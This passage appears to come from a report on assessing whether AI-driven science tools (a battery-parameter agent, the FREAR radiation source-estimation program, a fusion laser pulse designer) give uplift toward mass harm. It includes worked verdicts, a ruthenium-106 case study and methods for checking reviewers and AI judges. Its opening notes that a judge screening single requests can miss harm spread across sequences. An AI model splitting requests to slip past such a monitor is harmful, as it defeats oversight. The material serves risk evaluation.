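The assessor can look for this weakness by giving the judge whole sequences of requests as well as single ones. The test should include long sequences from legitimate projects to measure false alarms. The judge makes fewer errors when it considers what a user has learned in total and compares that with what legitimate users normally ask for. This requires the operator to keep records across sessions, which reduces privacy, and industrial users with confidential work may refuse.

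Reviewers of papers have a similar blind spot. One paper might publish a simulator, another a record of tests, and a third an agent that can use both. Each paper's reviewer can correctly decide that it adds little risk, while nobody considers the risk of the three combined.

### Experts with and without clearance

Human experts may suit the hardest cases because they can understand the physics and ask questions. For nuclear topics, though, it may be difficult to find experts who know enough to judge and are also free to explain their judgement.

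A reviewer without security clearance may not know which quantity matters. In the export-control example of a battery with five recovered parameters, someone who has never seen the figures for ordinary batteries can't tell that porosity is the important one. They may approve all five, or treat all five as sensitive because the battery sounds advanced. Asking ten such people doesn't help, because they may well agree with each other only because they all lack the same fact.

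This kind of ignorance is hard to detect from a reviewer's verdict, but it often shows in their reasons. A reviewer who writes "this is nuclear, so it is dangerous" or "this is basic physics, so it is safe" hasn't identified a step in a threat chain. The assessor should ask every reviewer which fact would change their mind. If only a government could know that fact, the question is beyond the reviewer's competence and should go to the government.

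A reviewer with clearance may know the answer but can't give it freely, because of the "no comment" policy. If the reviewer gives a verdict without reasons, the developer can't tell whether it reflects secret knowledge, ordinary caution or a misunderstanding of the tool. A reviewer with clearance may also lack the relevant secret knowledge, since people normally get access only to what their own work requires.

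There are partial ways around this. Officials can answer through a formal process that covers a whole class of tools, so that their answer doesn't single out one number. They can also help to build or test a filter, as they did with the nuclear classifier, without explaining every judgement to its users. A cleared expert can review harmless substitute cases, which they may discuss openly. If the expert reasons carefully about ten battery tools, the developer has some reason to trust their verdict on a tool the expert can't discuss.

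Experts can disagree sharply even when nothing is secret, as the technical and security experts in the Amazon study did over the biological plans. They can also be wrong as a group, as when experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do in the eight-week laboratory trial. A panel's confidence is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy, particularly on questions where its members have never found out whether they were right.

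### Checking the judges

The simplest check is a second rating from someone who hasn't seen the first. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of the risky tools and their mistakes are independent, only 4% will get past both. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they share, about 11% will. Two nuclear physicists from the same laboratory probably share more blind spots than a physicist and an export-control lawyer, so it helps to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

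Counting a tool as flagged when either of two reviewers flags it also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of harmless tools, together they flag 19%. This may be acceptable when a flag only leads to another look.

Raw agreement between reviewers can be very misleading when risky tools are rare. Suppose two reviewers don't read anything and each flags 5% of tools at random. They will still agree 90.5% of the time, mostly by both saying "safe". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

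κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the reviewers agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. For the two careless reviewers both are 0.905, so κ is 0, while perfect agreement would give a κ of 1. A high κ doesn't mean the reviewers are right, since people who overlook the same things will make the same mistakes.

The assessor can test a reviewer's accuracy only on cases with known answers. The assessor can mix some of these into the reviewer's ordinary work without saying which they are. They could be battery tools for which the assessor knows what each parameter reveals, what is public and how much time the tool saves. Well-known cases are unsuitable because the reviewer could recognise them, and so are cases that an AI reviewer may have seen in training.

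It takes many cases to show that a reviewer is good. Someone who catches all 20 hidden risky cases could still miss up to 14% of such cases in general, and it takes about 60 catches in a row to bring that down to 5%. Few physics projects can prepare so many. A smaller test is still worthwhile because it will quickly show whether a reviewer has a serious problem, such as missing six cases out of ten.

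Reviewers should write down their reasons before they discuss a case, since a confident colleague can easily talk others out of a correct objection. The reasons should name the harmful use, the kind of person who would gain and the tools that person already has. Reviewers who disagree about the score often disagree about one of these. For example, one may be thinking of a novice and the other of a state. Both scores can then be right, and the assessor should report them separately. If the reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether an equally good simulator is public, someone can check. If they still disagree, the assessor should report both scores and the reasons for them instead of an average, because scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two scores of 3.

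## Three assessments worked from start to finish

Each record below is an assessment of whether releasing the tool would materially increase anyone's ability to kill or injure large numbers of people, compared with what they could do using the tools and information public in December 2026. The verdicts are illustrations, and no government or developer has endorsed them.

The last column of each record separates evidence, which a second reviewer can check against published work, from the assessor's own judgement.

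### The battery agent

The battery agent is an easy case because the worst realistic outcome is a copied battery. The verdict would stay the same even if the assessor were wrong about the agent's accuracy or how much skill it requires. Chen and colleagues give a different reason, that the values it recovers are already public, but some aren't, and a rival who recovers one of those has learned a trade secret.

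| Entry | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tested on reconstructing existing cells. Users of the public code can replace the measured curve with a desired one, so it counts as a design tool | Evidence for the tests, judgement for the class |
| Legal status | The code, starting parameters and test data are public, which takes them outside US export rules. A value recovered from a new cell needs its own check | Evidence that they are public, judgement on the law |
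| Publicness | In scattered papers for well-studied cells; derivable by an expert for other cells on sale | Evidence for well-studied cells, judgement for the rest |
| Information added | Unknown, because the agent returns single values without a spread | Evidence |
| Path to harm | Commercial copying; no known route to serious harm (subject score 0) | Judgement |
| Test evidence | 200 simulated tasks and seven with real cells; no trial with people | Evidence |
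| Verdict | Publish | Judgement |
| Confidence | High | Judgement |
| What would change it | Connecting the agent to a simulator of something hazardous | Judgement |

The entry on information added is the least satisfactory. Chen and colleagues checked how errors in the parameters affect predictions for charging conditions that the fit hadn't used. Parameters that were 5% off gave curves that were 1.5% to 2% off, while the published starting values gave curves that were 7% to 29% off. This is useful to an engineer who wants to predict how a cell will behave, but less useful to someone who wants the parameters themselves, because the parameters can be 5% off even when the curve is only 2% off.

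The assessor should also consider sabotage, since batteries can catch fire. Chen and colleagues warn users not to apply the recovered values to overcharging, mechanical damage or thermal runaway (overheating that feeds itself) without independent physical tests. The simulator also finds no solution for some extreme combinations of parameters. The agent is therefore least reliable in the conditions a saboteur would care about. It's also hard to see how knowing an electrode's porosity would help a saboteur.

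### Source estimation and the ruthenium-106 cloud

Source estimation infers the place, time and size of a release from radiation monitor readings. It helps protect the public when nobody announces an accident. Sørensen (2022), in *Source Localization by Inverse Methods (SLIM)*, gives the example of Chernobyl, where the Soviet authorities took two days to declare the accident.

In 2017 European laboratories also detected a radioactive release that no one had announced. On 2 October an Italian laboratory told an informal network of colleagues that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, in the air in Milan. Reports from the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway followed the same day. Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) collected more than 1,100 air measurements in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*. The highest, from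 Romania, was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one radioactive decay every six seconds in each cubic metre of air. That concentration was no threat to health, but finding ruthenium over so wide an area implied a large release.

IRSN (2018), the French institute for radiation protection, set out to find where the ruthenium had come from and how much had escaped. No country reported an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked European countries for their measurements so that it could recommend protective action if necessary, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*.

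The method starts with a simulation of the wind, which predicts how much each monitor would register for every unit released at a given place and time. These contributions add up, so the forward model is a sum:

φᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · Sⱼ

Here φᵢ is reading i, Sⱼ is the amount released at place and time j, and Mᵢⱼ is the sensitivity of that reading to that release. The inverse problem is to find S from φ.

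Suppose there are two monitors and two possible release sites, A and B. In the simulation, the first monitor reads 2 for every unit released at either site, and the second reads 1 for every unit released at A and 4 for every unit released at B. The actual readings are 600 and 300. A release of 300 units at A matches both. No single release at B does, because it would have to be 300 units to match the first reading and 75 to match the second. But if the simulated wind carries twice as much material to both monitors as the real wind did, the true release at A was 600 units, and the fit is still perfect. An error in the simulated weather can therefore change the estimated amount without making the fit worse.

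Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, used measurements of ruthenium that had settled on the ground or fallen with rain. Their search area had 4,000 grid squares. Simulating a release from every square at every possible time would have taken thousands of runs, so they ran the simulation backwards from each of their 30 readings. Their program, FREAR, is open source, and its developers built it for nuclear emergencies and for checking compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear tests.

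The choice of weather data made a large difference at two Swedish sites. With coarse data, the simulation predicted about a hundredth of the ruthenium that laboratories had measured there. With finer data, its predictions were still too low by factors of six and nine.

Differences like these help explain why estimates of the total disagree. *Source estimation of an unexpected release of Ruthenium-106 in 2017* (Western, Millington and colleagues, 2020) used 473 air measurements to estimate the total at 441 terabecquerels (TBq), give or take 13. A terabecquerel is a trillion decays per second, and 441 TBq of ruthenium-106 weighs 3.6 grams. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* (Saunier and colleagues, 2019) estimated about 250 TBq, also with a stated uncertainty of 13. The gap between the two estimates is more than 14 times that uncertainty. Western and colleagues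 attribute it to differences in the wind models, the weather data and the assumed duration of the release, and warn that their stated uncertainty is probably too low.

Van Leuven and colleagues list these two estimates and five others, by Sørensen (2018), Shershakov and colleagues (2019), and groups led by Le Brazidec, Tichý and Tollose (all 2021).

| Study | Place | Amount (TBq) | Date in September 2017 |
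|---|---|---|---|
| Sørensen | Mayak | 1,100 | 26 |
| Shershakov and colleagues | South and Central Urals | 500 | 25–26 |
| Saunier and colleagues | Mayak | 250 | 26 |
| Western and colleagues | Mayak | 441 | 24 |
| Le Brazidec and colleagues | An area that includes Mayak | 200–450 | 25–26 |
| Tichý and colleagues | Mayak | 130–344 | 25–26 |
| Tollose and colleagues | Mayak | 620 | 23–26 |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest, but the studies largely agree on the place. Mayak is a nuclear complex in Russia's southern Urals that reprocesses spent reactor fuel. The readings alone don't identify Mayak as the source. Western and colleagues found other spots in the region slightly more likely, but could find no other plausible source there. The missing information came from a map of known nuclear sites, much as it came from a handbook for the lime. The seven studies also used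 overlapping sets of measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

Tests with simulated readings give a rough idea of how much the method adds. With deposition data from an invented release at Mayak, one of FREAR's two main methods excluded about 70% of the search area. If every square was equally likely beforehand, that was a gain of log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 1.7 bits. The other, a Bayesian method, excluded nearly all of the area and put the source almost exactly at Mayak. But these tests had no errors in the weather or the measurements, so real results will usually be worse.

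Estimates for small, local releases can depend on even more favorable assumptions. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification for a Radiological Plume Source Identification* (2025) assumes a known release time and a known, uniform wind, and models the air in two dimensions. It acknowledges that the estimates would be less certain if the release time were unknown.

### Exposure and weapon uplift

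Source estimation can reveal what an operator or a state hasn't disclosed, and in 2017 chemical analysis of the filters revealed even more. The filters held almost nothing but ruthenium. That ruled out a reactor accident, which would have released many other substances, and pointed to fuel reprocessing. Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which decays faster than ruthenium-106, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. From this ratio, Masson and colleagues concluded that the fuel had left its reactor less than two years earlier, which is unusually recent for reprocessing. They suggested that the release might be linked to making a radioactive source for a neutrino experiment in Italy. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* also found the ruthenium consistent with civilian activity.

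Russian officials had suggested that a satellite burning up in the atmosphere could be the source. If so, mountain stations should have measured more ruthenium than valley stations, but they measured less. Mayak and Russian officials still denied responsibility in 2019, according to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), and nobody has officially declared a release.

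All of this is exposure, which tells people what someone else did, rather than weapon uplift, which would help them do something harmful themselves. FREAR's Bayesian method estimates five numbers: latitude, longitude, start time, end time and the amount released. None of them describes how to make or obtain a weapon. Exposure could become uplift if it led thieves to an unknown store of dangerous material, but Mayak's location was already public.

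A wind simulation can also run forwards and predict where a deliberate release would spread. That risk comes from the simulation, a separate public program. FREAR adds nothing to that risk because it only interprets the simulation's output.

| Entry | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reconstruction of a past event from measured data | Evidence |
| Legal status | FREAR and the 2017 measurements are public. A result about a suspected nuclear test would need its own check | Evidence that they are public, judgement on the law |
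| Publicness | Place derivable by experts; amount published with conflicting values; no confirmation from an operator | Evidence |
| Information added | A likely region and date; the amount only to within a factor of about eight | Evidence |
| Exposure | Considerable: a likely operator and, with chemistry, the kind of work | Evidence |
| Path to harm | No step in building a weapon uses the recovered numbers | Judgement, based on the list of parameters |
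| Test evidence | Simulated releases with known answers; seven studies that mostly agree on the place; no confirmed true value | Evidence |
| Verdict | Publish | Judgement |
| Confidence | High that there is no material weapon uplift, moderate on the place, low on the amount | Judgement |
| What would change it | Adding confidential data, or an objective other than explaining measurements | Judgement |

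A government may consider it harmful to be exposed as the source of a release. The verdict excludes this from misuse because people downwind have a strong interest in knowing about the release. But a wrong estimate could lead people to blame an innocent operator. Romania had the highest reading, for instance, but stations across the country detected the cloud at about the same time, so it must have spread out while travelling from far away. Anyone who publishes an estimate of the source should therefore include the full range of plausible locations.

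### The laser pulse system

The laser pulse system is harder to judge. It passes the test for a design tool because its users can ask for more energy than a known pulse produces. But a pulse shape is only a set of instructions for a laser, and using it also requires a suitable laser, precisely made fuel pellets and instruments to measure the result. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues write that access to such facilities is limited and experiments are expensive. The 300 laser shots they used for retraining were the complete record to date.

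| Entry | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Design in a known region | Evidence |
| Legal status | Unresolved. US rules don't presume that inertial fusion is unclassified, and export control may cover unpublished weights | Judgement; needs a lawyer and possibly the Department of Energy |
| Publicness | The method is public and the developers promise the code. They don't promise the trained weights, simulations or shot records | Evidence |
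| Information added | A mean gain of 17.74% in simulated yield over pulses that already performed well | Evidence |
| Path to harm | Indirect, and blocked for nearly everyone by the lack of a laser and pellets (subject score 1) | Judgement |
| Test evidence | 60 improved pulses checked in the full simulator; none fired; no trial with people | Evidence |
| Verdict | For users without a laser, little added risk. Publish the method and code after the legal check, and the weights too if the check allows it | Judgement |
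| Confidence | Moderate | Judgement |
| What would change it | A user who already has the facility | Judgement |

A design has no true value to recover, so the information entry isn't in bits. The gain in performance is more useful, but it doesn't measure uplift, because Luna Gutierrez and colleagues compare their system with other algorithms, not with skilled designers who have the same simulator.

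The subject score of 1 is the most debatable entry. Governments also use large fusion lasers for research that supports their nuclear weapons, so the subject isn't as harmless as batteries. But a better laser pulse is many steps removed from a weapon, which contains no such laser. An assessor without security clearance can't know whether weapon designers are particularly interested in any of the twelve outcomes the system predicts. Confidence in the verdict is therefore only moderate, even though most of the entries above it rest on good evidence.

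### Changing one fact

Suppose the developers add a performance objective to the battery agent, so that a user can ask for the highest capacity. The verdict would stay the same, because users could already ask for more capacity by drawing a better curve, and a better battery is still not a route to serious harm. If the developers instead connected the agent to a simulator of a hazardous process, the subject score would no longer be 0 and the assessor would have to start again.

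For source estimation, suppose someone bundles FREAR with unpublished data from the worldwide network of stations run by the organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty. Masson and colleagues note that outsiders can get the network's data only by signing a confidentiality agreement. The assessor would still recommend publishing the program, but without the data. The assessor would also need to reconsider the entry on the path to harm, because detailed records of what the network detects might interest a state that wants to hide a test. An organisation with access to the data could run the program itself and, if its agreement allows, publish only the likely region and date.

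The extra data would probably improve the estimated place more than the estimated amount, because more readings can't correct a faulty wind simulation.

The verdict on the laser pulse system changes the most when we consider a user who already has the laser instead of a random user. Suppose, using invented figures, that one user in 1,000 can get access to a suitable laser, and that the system raises the chance of finding a good enough pulse from 50% to 70%. A random user's chance of having both the laser and the pulse then rises from 0.05% to 0.07%, while for a user who already has the laser it rises from 50% to 70%.

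An established laboratory might gain less than this, because it has experienced designers and its own simulator, and might find a good pulse 90% of the time without help. A state with a new laser and few designers would probably gain the most. Such a state could also adapt the system to its own equipment fairly easily. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues retrained a small part of the model so that users could fix one feature of the pulse, such as the power of its first peak. The retraining took only ten passes through the training data, and the new pulses missed the requested value by 3.4% on average.

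For such a user, the evidence no longer supports a verdict of little added risk. An open release would reach this user too, so the stricter verdict should decide how the weights are released. The developers can still publish the method and code if the law allows, but they should offer the weights only to verified users. This matters most for the version retrained on real shots, which outsiders would find very hard to reproduce. The restriction would hinder science fairly little. Few laboratories can fire these pulses, so checking them one by one is feasible, and researchers in other fields can train the published method on their own simulators.
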